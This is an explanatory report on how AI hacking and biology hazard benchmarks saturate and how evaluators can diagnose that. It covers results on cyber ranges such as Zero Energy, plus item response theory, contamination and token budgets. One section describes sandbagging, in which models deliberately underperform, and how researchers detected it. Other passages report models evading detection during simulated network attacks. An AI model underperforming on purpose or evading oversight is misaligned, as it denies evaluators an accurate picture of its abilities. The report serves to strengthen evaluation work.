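AISI has the longest public record on single challenges. Its suite has 95 tasks, each testing one skill, at four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in December 2025, put the success rate on apprentice-level tasks at under 9% in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that would require up to ten years of human experience. The best model's success rate on expert tasks rose to 73% within about a year,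 according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The expert tasks have also begun to rank models less well. gentic.news, an AI news site, lists AISI scores on them of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The Mythos Preview score is 4.4 points below the 73% that AISI first published, perhaps because AISI changed the tasks or ran the test again. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are only 2.8 points apart, too close for the test to show which is better, though it still separates both from GPT-5.4.

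Token budgets also limit comparisons between levels. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. It averaged ten runs for older models and five for newer ones.

### How fast task length doubled

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate the length of the tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI can extend the trend in these estimates by adding harder tasks, as long as someone can estimate the human time for each.

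In late 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By early 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and in May it reported that the newest models had exceeded even that trend. The length multiplies by about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and by about 5.9 at the second, so tasks planned a year ahead using the first estimate would have been less than half as long as the second estimate required.

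These estimates get less reliable as the tests fill up. An evaluator finds the longest task a model can handle by seeing where it begins to fail. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on extrapolation or on a few hard items. Mythos Preview had not reached that point on the expert tasks, which it failed about a quarter of the time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying in December that it saw no evidence the acceleration would slow down.

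### Known flaws in real software

Competition puzzles are artificial, so test writers also built items from flaws found in real programs. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a known flaw in an open-source program and must reproduce it. Anthropic reported scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models had tied at 1.00 on Cybench, but they scored differently on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview had only 17 points left to gain.

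GPT-6 Astra had reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, so OpenAI also reported its result on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, close to its score on the harder ExploitGym.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% has at least two possible causes. Astra may have learned about the older flaws during training, since public descriptions and fixes accumulate after people report a flaw. The recent flaws may also be harder. Either would make the rebuilt version more useful than the original for measuring what a model can do with an unfamiliar flaw. But newer models will have been trained on descriptions of these flaws too, so a version built this way goes out of date even if nobody leaks its items.

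### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI began moving away from single-puzzle tests before those tests filled up. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem explained that the institute had started by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges, but these were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges, with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools, and based their design on its analysis of how attackers might use AI.

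The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting completed steps provides more information than counting finished runs. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, but Opus 4.6 would have scored zero if only finished runs counted.

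Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI expects a larger budget to raise the scores further. A range result therefore measures a model at a given budget. Maintainers who raise the budget for a new model have to rerun the old models at that budget too, or the trend will partly reflect the larger budget.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the office-computer part of the range and never reached the industrial part. AISI pointed out that the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Any test whose steps depend on one another can have this problem, because when a model fails early, its ability on the later steps is not measured.

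A month later the gap had closed. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, and gentic.news gives 2 of 10 for an earlier test of the model.

If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing a run, their results over ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be partly or wholly luck. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had solved it, though the newer version's 3 successes in 10 attempts are also a small sample.

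In April, when the best model still failed seven of ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on each machine, and real-time response to incidents.

### Zero Energy

AISI built several harder ranges after April. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The network has separately administered parts for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software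 on individual machines.

Zero Energy also differs from the earlier ranges in having no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this and the stronger security controls as the main differences from The Last Ones. A model started with a network connection but no login details. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

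The range took five months to design, build and secure. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models did so the first time AISI used the range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

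GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with a median run of 42.6 hours, so the two models could still be distinguished by time and cost, though not by success rate.

A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed twelve times out of twelve about one time in twenty, and a model with a 76% chance would succeed eleven times out of eleven about as often. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore differ quite a lot in reliability without these results showing it. The gap between them and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck unless AISI gave Sol only a few attempts.

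Zero Energy went from unsolved to solved on every attempt between two models that OpenAI released about three months apart. The scoring may be part of the reason. The Last Ones has 32 known steps that an evaluator can count, but partial progress is harder to define in advance on a range with no planted route. A range with a single goal can distinguish models only while they succeed some of the time, and apparently no model that AISI tested solved Zero Energy only some of the time.

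If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it roughly doubles during the five months it takes to build a range like this. A range that must stay hard for a year after it opens would need to be about 12 times as long as what models could handle when work began, or about 4.4 times as long at the older estimate of eight months per doubling. These simplified figures treat length as the only source of difficulty, but they show how a careful team using the eight-month estimate, which was reasonable in 2025, could aim too low.

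Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security. It took the behaviour as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

A router misconfiguration in the range accidentally let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login details, but they were in effect already inside the network. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "assumed compromise". The results therefore provide no evidence about whether either model could have got in from outside.

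The mistake probably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, because Sol had the same advantage if it started from the same position. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models starting both outside and inside it. That should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in, though the new scores will not be directly comparable with the first results.

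Other conditions favoured the models. Individual machines on the range had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it did not work well inside a simulation. The systems had no software updates from September 2026 or later, so they lacked fixes that a well-run company would have installed by the time of the test. The goal was narrow, and the evaluators had disabled the models' safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get around the hacking safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

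In some ways the range was harder to attack than many real targets. It was small, with no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that accumulate in most companies. It also had no cloud services, whereas most organisations now use outside providers to manage identities and security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

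AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might have improved the results. But the bound applies only to this range, which had no defenders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own.

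Haigh also expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027, because AISI reports that they are four to six months behind the frontier. Zero Energy can no longer separate the strongest models, but it may still be hard for downloadable ones.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers, found that one of its three suites, FrontierCyber, still had considerable room for higher scores. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber as 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. As in Zero Energy, the model gets an objective that an evaluator can check, and nobody has planted a flaw or a route for it to find. Some challenges require the model to find a flaw that nobody has reported (a zero-day), while others require it to exploit a known flaw in a realistic setup.

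GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the suite. Irregular groups the challenges into four tiers by predicted difficulty.

| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Except for Elite, where neither model solved any challenges, the tiers did not match how hard the challenges were for the models. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, though the percentages are less reliable for tiers with few challenges. Experts who rate a challenge before anyone has tried it may be judging how hard it would be for a person, and models have different strengths. A maintainer who adds "harder" items by expert judgment alone might therefore add some that current models can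 already solve.

FrontierCyber's 140 unsolved challenges may not last long. If the next model gained 52 challenges over Astra, as Astra did over Sol, it would solve 138, or 61%. If it improved by the same proportion instead, it would solve about 217, and only the Elite tier would be likely to have much room left. That tier doesn't distinguish Astra from Sol, since both scored zero, but it would register the next major improvement.

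Real software also makes the test harder to maintain. Astra found several previously unknown flaws during the evaluation, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is reporting them to the relevant parties and withholding the technical details because some may still be present in products. Once the makers fix a flaw, a challenge that depended on it may become harder or change altogether on the updated product. Irregular avoided this problem, perhaps deliberately, by comparing the two models on one fixed version of the suite. Realistic targets also need exact descriptions. In one case Astra broke a browser component, but the test ran with a protection switched off that an attacker would normally also have to defeat.

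The model that solved Zero Energy in every completed run solved none of the Elite challenges, and Irregular concluded that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI also called Zero Energy hardened, but the two results are compatible because "hardened" can describe anything from a well-configured company network to a product whose maker has spent years removing flaws.

Irregular's other two suites were closer to full. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which a model must plan an attack and recover from setbacks. Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, up from 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The suite is therefore nearly full if one success in several attempts counts as solving a scenario, but the average success rate leaves 41 points of room.

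The Atomic Challenges suite has 22 narrower tasks in three areas. Astra averaged 100% in network attack simulation, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%. In evasion, the third area, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. A single average for the suite would have hidden that two areas were saturated while the new model had made no measurable progress in the third.

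### Tests with active defenders

The flat evasion scores matter because most of the other tests do not penalise a model for attracting attention. In AISI's ranges in April, a model could set off a security alert without consequence, and in Zero Energy nobody was there to respond to one. An attack that works under those conditions might fail against defenders who notice it and cut off access.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that single challenges may be close to saturation, and that ranges of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be too. They argue that useful tests will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that AI may also be helping defenders, which tests of attack alone don't measure. A model's score could therefore rise while the balance between attackers and defenders stayed the same.

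Such tests would be more complex and expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill. A model might beat one team and lose to another, so two evaluators could get different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. Tests with automated defences would be easier to repeat, because an evaluator could run the same software against every model. Human defenders would be more realistic, but they get tired, learn from earlier attacks and must be paid for every hour of a run that may last more than a day. AI defenders could improve along with the attackers, which would keep the test hard but make scores from different years harder to compare.

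## Checking whether a test is saturated, and why

Tests with active defenders would cost far more than the puzzles they replace, so a maintainer should find out why scores on the old test have levelled off before paying for a new one. Harder items help only when models can already solve the existing ones. Scores also level off when the answer key contains mistakes, when models decline items or when evaluators stop runs too early. The checks below go roughly from least to most expensive, starting with those that need only stored results.

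| Cause | Sign in the results | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| True ceiling | Recent models solve nearly every item, run after run | Harder items |
| Too much noise | Gaps between top models are smaller than the error | More runs, and more items that models sometimes fail |
| Wrong keys or broken tasks | Scores stop below 100%, and strong models agree on the same "wrong" answer | Repair the items and rescore |
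| Contamination | Scores are much lower on fresh items of the same kind | Fresh, unpublished items |
| Refusals | Models decline many items, mostly on sensitive topics | A version of the model without safeguards |
| Small budget | Success is still rising when runs hit the cap | A larger budget, for old models too |

### The spread among the top models

A test separates two models only if the gap between their scores is larger than the error in those scores. For a model that gets a share s of n items right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about √(s(1−s)/n). The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. On the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, so the standard error of their gap is about 3.9 points. The gap would need to be about 7.7 points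 to be clear at the usual 95% level, so these scores don't show which model is better. The test does separate Sol from o3, which scored 43.8%.

That formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. An evaluator who has kept each model's answers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A two-point gap on 322 questions is about six questions. If the models differed on 20 questions and split them 13 to 7, a split at least that uneven would come up in 20 coin tosses about a quarter of the time. If they differed on only eight and split them 7 to 1, a split at least that uneven would come up in eight tosses about one time in fourteen.

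Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, applied this kind of check to 60 text-only benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the error in that gap to get a ratio R, then computed a saturation index, exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the gap is well within the error and near 0 when the gap is much larger. The index was at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those.

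The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. A 322-question test whose top five models score between 44% and 54% has an index of about 0.70 with the square root, on the border of high saturation, but about 0.001 with the full number of questions. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order), so it is more trustworthy than the count.

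Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because the index depends on measurement error, which shrinks as items are added. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, though only four of the 60 were private. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of a similar age, which is encouraging for hazard tests, since specialists write most of them.

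Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when the top models are indistinguishable and close to the best attainable score, and stagnant when they are only indistinguishable. Their index has no term for how high the scores are, so five models bunched around 40% can get the same value as five around 95%. A fixed cut-off score does not solve this either. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that scores can compress well below the top of the scale, depending on which models an evaluator compares and how. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

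*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach, rating 158 benchmarks from the results that developers reported for 117 models. Each rating gives about equal weight to how widely models' scores vary, how much room is left for scores to rise (including a projection of the average score 30 days ahead), and for how many capable models developers report results. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ranked first with 0.68, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranked 140th with 0.22.

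The third part of the index, which rewards wide reporting, makes it less suitable for a hazard suite. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, scored only 0.12 for remaining room but ranked 16th overall, helped by results reported for 61 models. Wider use does not make a hazard test a better measure of danger. The measure of spread is also lenient, since it counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range, however few items the test has. HumanEval, an old coding test, got a perfect spread score based on four models. Maintainers could still use the index's projection, which gives early warning that a test is nearing saturation.

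### Error between runs

The standard error formula covers chance in which items the writers chose. Scores also vary because models answer the same item differently from one run to the next. Suppose a model always solves 30 of 40 challenges and has an even chance on each of the other ten. Its score then varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and averaging five runs cuts that to about 1.8. A six-point gap between two such models would mean little after one run each but would be fairly clear after five.

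Repeating runs does not make up for having too few items. Five runs on 40 challenges accurately show how a model does on those 40, but not how it would do on 40 others. In its hacking results, AISI accounts for chance variation in both the runs and the choice of tasks by resampling them together 1,000 times and reporting how much the estimate varies. If the gap between the top models is larger than the error from either source, the test still works and the evaluator can stop here.

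### Items that every recent model solves

When the top models' scores are within error of each other, the next step is to tabulate the results with a row for each model and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* has a public example covering eight models from 2024 and all 40 challenges.

Items that every recent model solves add the same number of points to every score, which makes differences on the remaining items look smaller. Suppose every model solves 60 items of a 100-item test, and two models solve 20 and 30 of the other 40. They score 80% and 90% on the whole test, but 50% and 75% on those 40 items.

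In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) had to drop 8% of nearly 21,000 items because all their generative models gave the same answer, usually the right one. Their 114 models ranged from very small ones to the strongest available. The share of such items would be higher among only the strongest recent models, so a maintainer should calculate it over the last two or three generations. If these items make up most of the test, the test really is saturated and needs harder items.

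### Item response theory

Counting solved items treats all items as equal. Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, instead gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty on the same scale. It also gives each item a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models. The chance that a model solves an item is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

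A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. With a = 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model four units above solves it 98% of the time. A larger a makes the chance of success rise more steeply with ability.

The information an item gives about a model is a² × p(1−p), where p is the model's chance of passing the item and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information is greatest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero when the model is almost sure to pass or fail. The standard error of the model's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the items.

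Suppose a test has 40 items with difficulty 0 and a = 1. For a model of ability 0, each item gives 0.25 of information, the total is 10 and the standard error is 0.32. For a model of ability 4, the probability of a correct answer is 0.982, each item gives about 0.018, the total is 0.71 and the standard error is 1.19, almost four times as large. Reducing the error to 0.32 for the stronger model would take about 566 items of difficulty 0 or 40 items of difficulty 4, so adding harder items improves a saturated test more than adding items of the same difficulty.

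Perfect scores are especially uninformative. On these 40 items, a model of ability 3 gets full marks about 14% of the time, a model of ability 4 about 48% and a model of ability 5 about 76%. Two models can therefore both score 100% even when one fails such items seven times as often as the other. A model that solves all 40 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence, because a model with that failure rate would solve all 40 about one time in twenty. The simple formula for standard error misses this uncertainty because it gives zero for a perfect score.

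AISI ran into this problem with its narrow hacking tasks, the longest of which would take a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed some expert-level tasks but succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so AISI could put only a very loose upper limit on the length of task they can handle.

Items with high discrimination go out of date fastest. When an item's difficulty matches the model's ability, an item with discrimination a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1. Once the model's ability is four units above the difficulty of both items, the a = 2 item gives only about a thirteenth as much information as the a = 1 item. A test made of high-discrimination items would work very well for one generation of models and then stop working almost at once, as Zero Energy did.

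### What item analyses have found

In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to identify what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that they think matter for real-world risk. That link to risk comes from theory, and item statistics cannot confirm it.

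Gains like these can barely show in an average. If only 30 of a test's 200 items still separate models, a new model that solves ten more of them gains just five percentage points overall. A maintainer who saw only the total might think progress had nearly stopped.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers truthfully, so the results apply to hazard tests only by analogy. Three broad abilities explained 77% of the differences between models, compared with 47% for a single ability. Three sets of 25 selected items, together less than 2% of the total, ranked new models on those abilities in a similar order to the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89.

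Random sets of the same size did almost as well on two of the three abilities, at 0.90 and 0.87, which suggests that many of the items repeat one another. A test can therefore measure less than its number of items implies. Scoring a whole hazard suite on a single ability scale would probably also be wrong, since a model can get better at exploiting flaws without getting better at evading detection.

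*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) included results from 29 models on a hazard test, the biology questions of WMDP. A few of the 1,273 questions accounted for most of the test's ability to distinguish between models. An adaptive procedure, which picks each question according to the model's earlier answers, needed 78 questions to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full test, while 78 random questions reached 0.86. Spagliardi and colleagues also suggest that WMDP is less prone to ceiling effects, because no model scored above 95%. But they count wrong answers as safe, so a high score means that a model got most questions wrong, and the lack of scores above 95% doesn't show whether models are close to answering every question correctly.

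On another of their benchmarks, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, yet their estimated abilities differed widely. Much of that difference is visible without item response theory. The benchmark has 1,000 items, so a model scoring 95.7% failed 43 of them, while a model scoring 99.9% failed only one. A long test can therefore still separate models whose scores are too high for a 40-item test to tell them apart.

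### Items that no model solves

Items that no recent model solves may be the most useful ones in the test, or they may be broken. The best model in 2024 failed 33 Cybench challenges. Later models solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, so at least 28 of those 33 were hard but not broken. Broken items were a bigger problem in SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test. Akhtar and colleagues recount that OpenAI examined it and found that many tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

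Land and Bikel built a statistical test for wrong answer keys. Stronger models are normally more likely to match the key, but when the key is wrong they are less likely to match it, because they more often find the right answer. For each item, Land and Bikel compared how well these two patterns fitted the models' answers, then ranked items by the difference. According to their reference labels, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well: 91.5% of its top 200 had wrong keys.

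These figures may be too optimistic for hazard tests. The reference labels came from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models, so models partly marked other models' work. For the one expert-written science test in the set, Land and Bikel assumed that every key was correct, because judging the keys takes specialist knowledge. Judging the keys of biology hazard tests does too. Models trained on similar data may also share a misconception that a virologist would not have. A maintainer can use the method to choose items for specialists to recheck, but the specialists should decide which keys are wrong.

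Hacking tasks and other tasks graded by software need a different test of soundness. Someone who knows the intended solution should carry it out in the same setup that the models get. If the software rejects the solution, the task is broken.

Fixing errors in a test can show that it is closer to saturation than it appeared. Suppose a 100-item test has eight wrong keys and the best model scores 90%, matching none of the wrong ones. With those items removed, it scores 90 out of 92, or 98%. Most of the apparent room for improvement above 90% came from the wrong keys, so the test needs harder items as well as a corrected key. Evaluators who store the models' answers can rescore them without running any model again.

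### Contamination

The clearest sign of contamination is that a model does much better on old items than on new ones of the same kind. The comparison works only if the new items are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee, as with the rebuilt ExploitBench.

Agreement with wrong answer keys is another sign. A model working out its own answer has little reason to match a wrong key, but a model that has seen the key might. On items with suspected wrong keys, Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with the key 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether the model had seen the items in training or its developers had tuned it towards the benchmark in some other way. Either would make its score a poor guide to ability.

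The remedy for contamination is new test items that the developers have not seen, which need not be harder than the old ones. If models still score near 100% on the new items, contamination was not the main problem.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Refusals can make a saturated test look unsaturated. The evaluator should record refusals for each item, because a total would not show that a model refused every item on one topic.

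The refusal-corrected score ignores how difficult the remaining items are, but item response theory can account for this. Suppose a test has 20 items of difficulty 0 and 20 of difficulty 2, all with a = 1, and two models both have ability 1. On average, a model that answers everything scores 50%, while one that declines the harder half has a corrected score of 73%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that ability estimates stay on a common scale when models answer different items, so both models would get the same estimate on average. This fails if a model tends to decline the items it would have got wrong, so testing a version without safeguards is still better when the evaluator can get one.

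A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for it by checking whether a model failed easy items while passing hard ones. On all items or only some, they told models that they were being tested and should act with maximum caution. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, the check caught over 90% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour on some items, but only 35% of those in which it changed on all of them. Comparing each model with an earlier estimate of its own ability caught 84% of the runs that changed on all items, but a newly developed model has no earlier estimate. They also note that a model trained to deceive might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

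### Too small a budget

Scores on a test can stop rising just because the token budget is too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a cap rules out the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that still show differences between strong models.

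A cap on tokens can also make the top models score closer together, because newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task the strongest models could handle from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since it gave the length of its longest as 12 hours. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling used the smaller budget, and for models from the past year the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, also concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to measure recent models' hacking ability.

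To check for this problem, the evaluator should run the model at several token budgets and plot its success rate at each. If the line is still rising at the highest budget, the score is only a lower bound. If it has gone flat, more tokens are unlikely to help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because models had no way to check their work as they can when running code. Question-and-answer biology tests may behave similarly, so this check matters most for hacking and other tasks that involve tools.

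### How far to trust item parameters

Estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed properties of the item. The zero point of the scale is usually the average ability of the models in the sample, so an item with difficulty 0 in a 2024 analysis may be far easier than one with difficulty 0 in a 2026 analysis. Putting the two analyses on a common scale takes separate work.

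Another problem with hazard tests is that few models take them. The information formula also works in reverse, so each model gives information about an item's difficulty. If eight models each had an even chance of answering an item with a = 1 correctly, their total information would be 2, and the standard error of the item's difficulty would be 0.71. Real models are rarely so well matched to an item, so the error would normally be larger. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that running the same model again reduces noise but does not add an independent test-taker.

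A large sample of models can also have less variety than its size suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. A sample can also leave out the models of interest. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and cautions that the results may not hold for larger frontier models.

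Even 192 models may not be enough to estimate reliably how well each item discriminates between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half and checked them on the other. With a standard fit, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination on two of the benchmarks. Adding assumptions that keep extreme values in check raised those figures to 68% and 76%. In a post about *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they say future models will need their own calibration.

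However, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that the estimated difficulty and discrimination of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, stayed fairly stable when the analysis left out each developer's models in turn. That analysis used 122 models. Such estimates are much less reliable for a hazard test that a developer has run only on its own last five or six models.

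When only a few models have been tested, counting the items that all or none of them solve is more reliable than fitting a difficulty to each item. Developers and institutes that run the same test could get better estimates by combining their results. They can replace the questions with code numbers, so the shared tables would show which items separate models without revealing any hazardous content.

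## Retiring a full test, or reading more from it

Once the checks show that models really can solve a test, its maintainer can keep it as a quick check on weaker models, get more information from it than the score, replace it with something harder, or drop it. A maintainer can also combine these options. AISI, for example, still runs its older hacking tasks while it builds new ranges.

### Keeping a full test as a quick check

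A test that no longer separates the strongest models may still separate weaker ones. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards and the developer can't withdraw them once people have copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compares two such models with older closed ones on 70 of the institute's 96 narrow hacking tasks. AISI chose these 70 to allow comparison with earlier results. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025 open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

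Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, but that was enough for this purpose. When AISI used all 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The method will stop working when an open-weight model gets close to full marks, because several closed models will then have the same score, which would fit a lag of almost any length. Zero Energy also has some use left, since AISI plans to run models from other companies on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

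Full tests can also catch mistakes in the evaluator's setup. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish tests that check whether a change has broken a model from tests that rank models or measure what they can do. In the first kind, a sudden drop matters more than the score itself. If a developer's models normally score near 100% on Cybench and a new one scores 70%, the likely causes are a broken tool, a filter left on, or a model underperforming on purpose.

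### Estimating ability from correct answers

Two models with full marks may have solved the items in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and several other groups, tests whether those differences can predict how the models do on harder items. It looks for them in the transcript of each attempt, which records the model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

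The researchers used past models so they could check their predictions. They grouped the models by half-year of release, usually eight to a group, and used each group as references for predicting the abilities of the next. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models had all solved it. They treated the remaining items as the harder ones and estimated every model's ability from those alone, using item response theory. They gave the methods they were comparing up to 100 saturated items and only the transcripts in which a model had answered correctly. The hacking items came from Cybench and InterCode, another collection of capture-the-flag challenges.

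The most accurate method was pairwise judging. One of the three strongest reference models acts as a judge. It reads two correct transcripts for the same item and picks the one that it thinks came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever transcript comes first. The researchers already know the reference models' abilities, so they can measure how strongly the judge's choices follow real differences. They call this the judge's sensitivity. Each comparison with a reference model then gives an estimate:

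ability of new model = ability of reference + ln((wins + 1) / (losses + 1)) ÷ sensitivity

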